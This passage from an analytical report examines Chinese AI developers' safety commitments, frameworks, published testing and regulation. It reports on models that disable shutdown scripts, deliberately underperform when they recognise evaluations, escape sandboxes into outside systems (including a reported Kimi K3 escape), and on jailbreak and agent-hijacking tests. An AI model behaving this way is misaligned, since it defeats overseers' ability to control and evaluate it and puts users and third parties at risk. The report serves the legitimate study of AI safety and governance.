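Singer's claim holds for how companies organise and describe their safety work, but not for the limits they accept. He acknowledges much of this, noting that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines while the Chinese text is more thorough about data and infrastructure. But he also writes that both sets of commitments promise red-teaming to identify severe threats. The Chinese clause does not mention severe threats, so a company could satisfy it by checking whether its model gives reliable legal advice.

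Singer also thinks the Chinese drafters drew directly on the Seoul commitments, because some of the wording is identical. If he is right, they had seen a clause on halting dangerous models and left it out. He suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. The July 2025 revision did not add red lines.

Singer was closer to right about what would happen next. He hoped more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at Paris, and two signed within two weeks. He also hoped they would publish safety frameworks, but they did not.

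### The Shanghai framework

The Chinese document closest to a Western safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for developers of general-purpose models. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the first version in July 2025 and the second in July 2026.

The framework grew out of what the laboratory calls the "45-degree law", the idea that safety should improve in proportion to capability. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) adds the "yellow line", an early warning that a model is approaching a dangerous level, and presents it as a complement to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. The laboratory borrows openly from Western practice here, but it is a state-backed institution, not one of the companies.

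The first version covered seven risk areas: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The second sets red lines for hacking, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control.

A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line marks the point where a developer must step up its precautions. Assessors judge how close a model is to these lines by looking at what it can do, who or what might cause harm with it, and the setting in which it runs. For example, a model that can find software flaws is less worrying when it is offered as a service to identified users than when anyone can download it. The developer then places the model in one of three zones and keeps reducing the risk until it is acceptable.

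The second version assumes that the developer controls access to its model, which is untrue of most leading Chinese models. Concordia AI and Zhipu therefore produced a companion in November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which keeps the same red and yellow lines but changes their consequences.

| Zone | Model behind the developer's own service | Open-weight model |
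|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reported problems |
| Yellow | Add safeguards such as identity checks on users and filters on questions and answers | Release in stages, or limit access to vetted users while evaluating whether to publish the weights |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend or postpone release |

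Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should reach a given zone at a lower level of capability, because its developer cannot monitor users or withdraw the model. They also want developers to retrain the model to remove its safeguards, as an attacker could, and then measure what it can do. They cite research in which as few as ten unrelated training examples undid an attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. They favour filtering out such knowledge before training, as Moonshot did with hacking, but note that a user can still supply the missing information later.

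Other parts of the companion are more lenient. Models well below the closed frontier need only "lighter-touch measures", so the standard loosens for Chinese companies each time an American competitor moves ahead. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and ask developers to review the trend. They leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it does. That reading is defensible, but it means the first such document with a Chinese frontier developer among its authors adds little on the danger at the centre of the American warnings.

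### Whether any company has adopted it

No Chinese frontier developer is known to have adopted the Shanghai framework as binding policy. Zhipu has come closest, in that three of its staff contributed to the companion. The companion appeared 21 months after Zhipu's own safety framework was due under the Seoul commitments. It does not take the place of that framework, because it makes recommendations to developers in general and does not commit Zhipu to hold back a particular model.

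Zhipu's behaviour is somewhat better evidence than its signature. When it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it cited the risk of misuse and let vetted security partners evaluate the model first. It then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This matches the treatment for the yellow zone, but Zhipu did it three months before the companion document existed, so the document describes Zhipu's practice more than it guided that practice. Tse and colleagues do not say which zone GLM-5.3 belonged to or what result would have stopped the release.

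The laboratory has applied the framework to other developers' models. In July 2025, its test report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* placed every model it evaluated in the green or yellow zone, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or for uncontrolled AI research. These third-party tests do not show that the companies that built the models have adopted the framework. The results are also less reassuring now, because Concordia AI said in August 2026 that the indices on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

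### Who could detect a broken promise

Outsiders can check very few of these promises. A company that signed the AIIA commitments decides for itself which risk baseline is "realistic" and which measures for an open model are "appropriate", and it need not publish either decision. If it skipped red-teaming before a release, only its staff and perhaps CAICT would know. The industry ministry's backing may give the promises more weight in China than a purely private pledge would have. But if a regulator learned of a lapse privately, that would not help foreign governments or competitors decide whether to trust the signatory.

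The Shanghai framework sets specific red lines, but the companion adds a good deal of discretion. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" that weighs a model's dangers against society's capacity to withstand them, so the same model could be acceptable one year and not another. This may be sensible risk management, but it also lets a developer defend almost any release.

The Seoul text sets a more demanding standard, that people should be able to assess whether a company has crossed its thresholds. Western companies have not always met it. xAI's limit for biological and chemical risks is an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted questions, but it measures this with an internal test, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Its limit for loss of control uses the honesty benchmark MASK and allows the model to be dishonest up to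 half the time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the published policies with risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and gives the policies low scores.

Signing safety commitments has not guaranteed good practice, in China or elsewhere. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) gave failing grades to three companies, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, each of which had signed one of the two sets of commitments.

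The clearest exception is the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework, since anyone can check whether a company has published one. Eight signatories appear to have missed it. The commitments carry no penalty, and companies may change their approach if they publicly explain the change.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company abandoned a voluntary promise when keeping it would have hurt the company most. Critics could object because they could compare the new policy with the old one. If a Chinese signatory relaxed its internal risk baseline, outsiders would have no earlier text to compare.

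## What Chinese developers test and publish

When Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it compared the model's coding skills with those of two Claude models. It published no benchmark results on hacking, resistance to attackers or safeguards, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government. When CAISI ran the missing tests, GLM-5.2 did badly on some and better than other Chinese open-weight models on others. Outsiders cannot tell whether Zhipu had favorable results and left them out or never ran those tests.

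### Who tests the models

The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* notes that Chinese companies must pass a content security assessment before they launch a model to the public. These assessments concern content, so a model could pass one without anybody measuring whether it can break into a computer.

CAICT, the state research institute behind much of the AIIA's work, tests for a wider range of dangers. In July 2025 it published risk ratings for 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated the risk as "controllable" for one model, low for three and medium for nine, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. The other two presumably rated worse, since ChinAI also reports that the institute's tests found high risks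 in Chinese models.

CAICT anonymises most of its results, but the companies may well receive their own scores privately and fix what they can, which would make the programme more useful than it looks from outside. Taking part in the 2026 round seems voluntary, since CAICT relies on the AIIA to bring companies in, although CAICT could download and test an open-weight model without the developer's help.

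The developers also describe their own tests. In a public document on its training methods, DeepSeek says that it carries out safety assessments and red-teaming, uses specialised data to bring its models closer to human values, and cleans its training data with automatic filters and human review. It also admits that it cannot guarantee that its models will not give false answers. The document gives a reasonable account of the process but no results for any particular model.

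Zhipu has done more, at least recently. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) described Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 and its "billion-dollar interpretability bet" as two of the most significant safety moves by a Chinese developer so far. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and they may one day find dangers that questioning the model would not reveal. For now, the spending shows that Zhipu takes the research seriously, but it provides little information about how safe the company's current models are.

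Chinese researchers publish a good deal about safety. Concordia AI's database recorded a couple of Chinese safety papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. The podcast's host estimated that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce from 50 to a few hundred a month. But most users of a new model need to know how that model behaves, and they can't learn this from a paper about a testing method or an older model.

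### A count of 857 releases

For its October 2026 report *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 to measure how often the nine frontier developers publish safety results for their own models. Arab48's Arabic account of the review, *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), describes the method. The researchers collected 741 models intended for products and 116 research models, and recorded each one's release date and licence and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards (developers' descriptions of their models), launch notes and technical papers for safety results.

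A release passed only if the company had published a figure or a substantive finding about harmful output, jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities in that specific model. A general statement that the company had evaluated a model or trained it to be safe did not count, so DeepSeek's document on its training methods would not have qualified.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
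|---|---|---|
| A safety result tied to a named model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of those, a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Claims about safety testing, but no figures | 10 | 1.2% |
| Testing known only from press or investor accounts | 3 | 0.4% |
| Nothing | 813 | 94.9% |

In 22 of the 31 cases, the company published its result only after launch. The delay matters most for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall if a late test reveals a problem.

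The 3.6% is easy to misread, however, because it depends heavily on how SemiAnalysis counted releases. It treated every size and dated version of a model as a separate release, and it did not apply the main model's result to smaller versions. A company that tested its flagship thoroughly and published nine smaller versions without separate results would score 10%. If the average model family had ten members and each of the 31 results belonged to a different family, the results would cover more than a third of the families, though those assumptions are probably too generous to the companies.

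The strict rule is defensible because shrinking or retraining a model can weaken its safeguards, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. But the rule makes comparing companies risky, since they divide and name their versions differently. SemiAnalysis itself warned against using its percentages to rank individual companies on safety.

Removing the research models would make little difference. Even if all 31 results belonged to models for products, the share would be only 4.2%. The time span probably matters more, since the review starts in 2021, well before developers anywhere routinely tested for dangerous capabilities. A count restricted to 2026 would better reflect what the companies do now.

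The researchers could not see private tests, and they stressed that finding no result in the material they searched does not prove that nobody ran a test. They also did not apply the same rules to American companies. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches. But they also release small variants and frequent updates, and if SemiAnalysis counted each of these separately, their percentages might be low too.

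In another respect, the count favors the Chinese developers, because a company could pass with a single toxicity score, which doesn't measure whether its model can help an attacker or resist being shut down. The 31 successes may therefore include few results relevant to the American warnings.

Another SemiAnalysis finding avoids most of these problems because it does not depend on counting small variants. SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering all three of hacking, biological risks and loss of control. Some developers may have published tests for one or two of these. But Amodei and his colleagues describe all three dangers, and readers could not have used a developer's published tests to check whether a leading Chinese model posed them all.

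### How the companies compare with Western ones

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades Chinese and Western companies by the same standards. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven researchers and governance experts, including Zeng Yi, assessed nine companies, three of them Chinese, on 37 indicators in six areas. The table gives their July grades in three areas and, for risk assessment, their grades from the previous edition.

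| Company | Risk assessment, December 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Current harms, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | B | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D+ | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | C- | D |
| xAI | D | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | D- |
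| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | D- |

Chinese developers publish less than the most open American ones, but so do other Western companies. Three American companies were graded well above all others on information sharing. Zhipu and Alibaba received the same grade as xAI, and DeepSeek received the same grade as the French company Mistral.

The Chinese companies do worse on risk assessment. All three fell to an F from a D or D+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Stricter grading may explain some of the drop, since Anthropic and OpenAI also scored lower, but xAI kept a passing grade and Meta improved.

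On current harms, by contrast, Zhipu and Alibaba got better grades than Meta, xAI and Mistral. The reviewers noted that Alibaba did better than expected on benchmark tests. They also found Alibaba more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and Zhipu more transparent than other Chinese companies. A developer can evidently build a fairly well-behaved model while publishing little about how it assessed the risks.

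The index is a weaker guide to how much testing the companies do internally. The reviewers used public material and the companies' answers to a survey. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not reply to the survey, according to *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report carried by NDTV. Neither did xAI or Mistral, which may help explain why all four are in the lower half of the index.

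FLI also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the July grades do not reflect GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or the staged release of GLM-5.3. Zhipu in particular might receive a higher grade if the panel reassessed it.

Mistral told AFP that the framework does not suit the way it develops models. The Chinese companies could make the same argument, since they also publish weights and so cannot monitor many of their users. This is a fair objection to grades that reward monitoring, but it does not excuse a lack of published test results. Those are as easy to provide for an open model as for a closed one, and arguably more important for an open model.

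### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

Zhipu had published the weights of GLM-5.2, so CAISI could run the model on its own servers without asking permission. CAISI tested how readily the model would help with dangerous requests and how easily an attacker could turn it against its user.

The testers began with 30 requests for help with cyber attacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, and still refused most when the testers added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. They then gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test in which a model must turn a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser into a working attack. GLM-5.2 never refused during these tasks, even though each could run to 300 messages.

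GLM-5.2's safeguards seem to have depended largely on how a request was worded. The model refused people who said they meant harm, but did the technical work when the request left the purpose unstated. Harmful and legitimate requests are hard to distinguish in cybersecurity because defenders also write attacks to test their own systems, but a criminal would have little reason to state his intentions.

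GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the details were correct, so the results do not show how much its answers would help someone make a weapon.

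GLM-5.2 did best in the tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a document for an AI agent to read and follow. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried succeeded in the main test. CAISI then used an automated system to devise attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these attacks than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

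In these tests, CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, including any separate filters their developers had placed around them, but it ran GLM-5.2 without added filters, as someone who downloaded it and set it up themselves would. This is a fair comparison of what users can obtain, but it does not show whether Zhipu trained its model less carefully. CAISI acknowledged that Zhipu's own online service might produce different results.

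The tests, however, make GLM-5.2 look safer against malicious users than it is, because CAISI only tried to persuade the model to comply and did not test a version with its refusals removed.

One might also question CAISI's neutrality. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and when NIST, which houses it, announced its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". CAISI has since credited GLM-5.2 with resisting hijacking, which suggests it doesn't publish only results that suit the secretary. Other researchers can repeat ExploitBench, but they have to trust CAISI for much of the rest because it keeps its tests for hijacking, malicious cyber requests and sensitive biology private.

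### Kimi K3 and the American models

In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI in testing Moonshot's new model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds the exact ExploitBench scores. UK AISI and CAISI also used The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps across about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

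| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was a clear advance on GLM-5.2 but still far behind the best American models. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report a few weeks earlier, so differences of a few points may come partly from how testers set up the test, but the gap with the American models is much too large to explain that way.

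A model that scores lower on hacking can do less harm, but a weaker model that always cooperates may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that often refuses. The institutes switched off the American companies' outer layer of safeguards, which is on in the public versions, to find out what the models could do at their best. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either exploit development or offensive operations, so its score reflects the help an ordinary user could get.

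Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models completed it in six or seven of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The exercise was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a way through.

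The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, they could run only a selection of cyber tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They did not report on biological questions or agent hijacking, so their assessment of Kimi K3's safety is less complete than CAISI's earlier assessment of GLM-5.2's.

Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity company, also reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a testing environment created by UK AISI. Unlike some American models, Kimi K3 did not then try to enter other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. Moonshot and UK AISI did not immediately comment, and the account comes from Frontier Security alone. It still gives outsiders a reason to ask what Moonshot has seen in its own tests.

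### Jailbreaks, and a bad result that DeepSeek published

According to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, DeepSeek's own technical papers show that people could jailbreak its model up to three times as often as comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a "risk control system" solved the problem.

Staff at the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, were not convinced and tried jailbreaks in English on DeepSeek's own website, where the system was presumably running. They easily obtained instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives. A trick that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier also worked on Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. When the group tried just one of the prompts on ChatGPT, OpenAI closed the group's accounts.

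These informal trials cannot show how often each model fails, but they do suggest that DeepSeek's remedy was less effective than the company claimed. DeepSeek deserves some credit because readers could compare its claim with its own earlier figure, while most companies publish nothing that would allow such a check.

Later tests by Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, suggest real differences between the Chinese developers. The laboratory tried "Do Anything Now", a prompt about three years old that tells a model to ignore its safety training. It worked on DeepSeek's V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The result is encouraging for Alibaba and Moonshot, but resisting such an old and well-known prompt is a low standard, so failing the test is more informative than passing it. Mindgard later broke through Kimi K2.6's safeguards with more elaborate instructions.

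### Models that recognise a test

All these results apply to ordinary use only if a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Neo Research examined whether this is so with a version of an Anthropic test that places a model in a fictional situation threatening its goals or continued operation. It measured how often each model recognised the situation as a test and changed its behaviour accordingly, a tendency it calls evaluation awareness.

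| Model | Developer | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | Zhipu | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 17% |

A high score means that testers should place less trust in a good result, because the model might have behaved worse if it had believed the situation was real. It does not mean that the model is dangerous. By this measure, a good result from the American model would be the least trustworthy.

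DeepSeek's low score is not very reassuring either. V4 Pro's written reasoning showed that it had recognised the scenario as fictional and as a test of its values, but the researchers thought it lacked the ability to act on this consistently. If they are right, a more capable successor might score higher.

Clement Neo, a co-founder of the laboratory, said that Western companies such as Anthropic had invested heavily in research on this kind of risk, while Chinese companies had focused on capability. He may be right about the spending, but Anthropic's model scored highest, so the scores provide no evidence that the research had solved the problem.

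Evaluation awareness could distort the results for both Chinese and American models. CAISI's openly malicious questions, for instance, look much more like a test than a long technical task does. GLM-5.2 might have refused many of those questions partly because it recognized a test, although a simpler explanation is that the questions stated a harmful purpose.

The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has raised a related suspicion about Chinese models in particular. In a report on their use in the United States, it found that their behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Neo Research's figures give this some support, but they apply at least as much to Claude. The committee also wants the United States to build an alternative to Chinese open-weight models, so it has a reason to emphasise dangers that are hard to rule out.

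Chinese developers could not answer such a suspicion just by publishing more of the usual test scores. When a company publishes a model's weights, outsiders can investigate more directly by examining the model's internal workings and retraining it to see what changes. Most of ByteDance's models are closed, so outsiders cannot do this with them, and the outside tests by CAISI, UK AISI and Neo Research concentrate on Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu.

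## How Chinese regulation and politics shape what companies say

One proposed explanation for the developers' reticence is political. On this view, a Chinese company answers to the regulator for its safety work, and warning the country about AI is the government's job. The company can therefore satisfy everyone whose approval it needs without publishing test results or taking sides on a slowdown. The rules support the claim that companies answer to the regulator, but the claim that public warnings are the government's job is largely inferred from how the authorities have treated outspoken businesspeople.

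### From a finished chatbot to a public launch

Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public must comply with the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The measures require a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes every major chatbot.

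TC260 set out the details in February 2024 in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*. The company does its own assessment of the model or hires an outside assessor, using a list of 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or separatism. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial misconduct, seven the rights of other people, and two the accuracy and reliability of answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

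| What the assessor checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | None | 4,000 items | 98 in 100 for software checks of a tenth of the data; 96 in 100 for people |
| The model's answers | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
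| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions. A national standard replaced the 2024 document in November 2025 and kept its general approach.

The company sends the assessment to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials there review the documents and test the model, then forward the file to the national CAC for the final decision. An app that runs on another company's approved model needs only a simpler local registration.

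In 2023, companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment in an interview in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. He said the approvals were essentially licences at first but have since become more like registration. Testing still takes many staff hours, the vast majority of them spent on political and social content.

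None of the 31 risks concerns a model's ability to find software flaws, help design a pathogen or resist being shut down. A company might include requests for bomb-making instructions among the questions its model should refuse, but that would measure how often the model refuses, not how much help it could give someone who got past the refusals. Preparing for this kind of test might explain why GLM-5.2's refusals depended so much on wording, though CAISI did not investigate the cause.

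The measures also exempt research and internal use. They do not cover an agent that damages its sandbox during training, as DeepSeek's agents did, because the company is not yet offering a service to the public.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

TC260 comes much closer to the American warnings in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has published every September since 2024. TC260 intended the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers on preventing AI risks. The 2025 version introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It also covered open-source models, employment and catastrophic risks more fully, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025).

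TC260 launched the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies took part in the work.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls in its preface for attention and vigilance about the prospect of recursive self-improvement, which is much weaker than the speed limits Amodei wants.

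TC260 is more specific about deception. It warns that a model pursuing a goal may acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse its user's instructions. It gives three examples from industry reports:

- Some models kept working after an instruction to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
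- Some recognised that they were in an evaluation and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and intruded into real outside systems.

The last example closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face, though TC260 names no company or model. The committee adds that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable, which is the problem Neo Research tried to measure.

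These passages are part of a much broader list of dangers. OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean commentary, points out that the framework also covers threats to ideological security, foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software, and loss of cultural diversity. A company could do a lot of work under the framework without addressing loss of control.

In its framework, TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority", but in the same sentence it gives development and security equal weight and makes preventing risk both the starting point and the ultimate aim. A company that wanted to release a model quickly and an official who wanted to stop it could each quote part of that sentence in support. TC260 also favours both regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials with some tolerance for mistakes) and prompt action against risks to human survival.

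The framework is guidance and is not binding by itself. According to OhmyNews, the framework's recommendations are supposed to be adopted first in national standards, then in industry rules, and finally in companies' own practice. Its appendix on agents, for example, recommends giving each agent a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, having a person approve high-risk operations, and revoking an agent's credentials when it is retired.

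That process can be slow. In January 2025, four months after releasing its first framework, TC260 published a plan for standards to implement it. Concordia AI reported in spring 2026 that the committee had still not updated the plan to match its second framework.

### Whether any rule requires a dangerous-capability test

SemiAnalysis claims that a Chinese laboratory can meet every rule that applies to it without running any dangerous-capability evaluations. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on Concordia AI's research, Ng sorts Chinese policy into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. SemiAnalysis's claim needs checking mainly against the binding layers.

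The generative AI measures deal with content. A newer regulation on AI companions requires parental consent for children under 14 and different modes for different ages, and bans virtual partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The revised Cybersecurity Law's clause on AI, described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, added no new binding duties for developers. None of these rules requires a company to find out whether its model could escape control or help with a serious cyber attack or a biological weapon.

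The guidelines on AI agents that the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued in May 2026 are harder to reconcile with the claim. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, they identify "operational loss of control" as a security risk and require developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls for high-risk sectors such as healthcare, and self-regulation for low-risk ones.

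A developer could still comply without running a dangerous-capability evaluation. For example, it could install a reliable way to stop an agent without testing whether the agent would try to disable it. The tiers also seem to depend on the sector where an agent is used, so a very capable agent doing ordinary office tasks might fall under self-regulation.

The guidelines are also softer than the press accounts suggest. In an unofficial translation on a personal blog, *chinas first policy framework for ai* (2026), the government promises to "support the development of mandatory standards" and to "encourage" companies to follow relevant standards. According to the summary in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, officials are still exploring an agent registration platform. The guidelines are also partly a plan to get agents into use, with a target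 of 70% adoption in major industries by 2027.

SemiAnalysis is therefore right about the published rules, as far as the available texts show, but those rules may soon change. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reports that by the end of July, standard setters had published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools, and that work on a mandatory national standard had official approval. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that the mandatory standard would be the first of its kind in the world. It would prove SemiAnalysis wrong only if it tests what agents can do, and not just the controls around them.

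Officials may also make requests that go beyond the published rules. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that the authorities had met major technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to the companies' most capable models. If officials also asked at such a meeting for a test of the models' hacking skills, outsiders would probably not know.

China could add such tests without building a new bureaucracy. Sheehan thinks the existing filing system would let the government respond fairly smoothly if it came to see AI-enabled cyber attacks as a threat comparable to forbidden content. But most of the testing expertise is outside that system. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory has the legal power to demand a company's model before launch, or that its findings automatically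 affect approval.

A comprehensive AI law could create that power, but China does not have one. Reports in 2025 suggested that the government had shelved plans for one, but reports in May 2026 suggested that it was speeding up work on it. Companies cannot learn from these reports what the law would require or when it would take effect. In spring 2026, Concordia AI thought it was unclear whether there would be a comprehensive law at all.

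Legal scholars have written draft laws to fill the gap. One from a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require developers of foundation models to assess risks and take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. It would apply the same duties to AI agents. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law have also called for standards and emergency procedures for extreme risks, and a group at Nanjing University has written a third draft. These proposals show that catastrophic AI risk has entered legal debate in China, but they have no legal force.

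### Safety as compliance

Alvin Wang Graylin visited the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 for the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation. He reported that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. His contacts close to the regulators defined safety as security and control of information. He found comparatively little attention to misuse involving biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI systems was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities.

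Graylin's account fits the filing procedure well, but he did not name his contacts or say how many laboratories he had spoken to. Several people also told him that American chip restrictions leave laboratories with too little computing power for testing. They may be right, but people who want the restrictions lifted have a reason to blame weak safety work on them.

Triolo attended the same conference and left more hopeful. He believed Chinese thinking about safety had changed a great deal since 2025, and saw leading developers taking part in technical workshops with research institutes and standards bodies. Much of his evidence concerns state-backed institutes such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, so both men could be right if the institutes' interest in frontier risk is growing faster than the companies'.

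Some companies have done more than the rules require. No published rule required Zhipu to let security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights, or DeepSeek to describe its agents' misbehaviour in a paper. These examples show that compliance is not the only motive, though they do not refute a claim about what laboratories generally do.

The lack of a legal requirement also cannot fully explain why Chinese companies differ from the leading American developers. Colville notes that the Trump administration largely lets American laboratories regulate themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety reports anyway. Compliance can explain the difference only if Chinese companies also see little benefit, or some danger, in doing more than the rules demand.

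Chinese AI companies might keep quiet about alarming test results to avoid tighter regulation, even if they did not fear political punishment. Announcing such a result could give regulators a reason to restrict a company's next model. Developers told Graylin that the existing constraints were already burdensome, and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

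Regulators have also given companies little reason to put loss of control first. CAICT ranked it a medium-to-low governance priority in a report described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Framework 3.0 gives loss of control more prominence but appeared only in September.

### What executives might fear

Chinese executives have seen what can happen to someone who criticises the authorities. In October 2020, Alibaba's founder Jack Ma attacked financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Within days, the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he had founded, and Ma largely disappeared from public view for several months. In April 2021, regulators fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. They later acted against the ride-hailing company Didi and the private tutoring industry.

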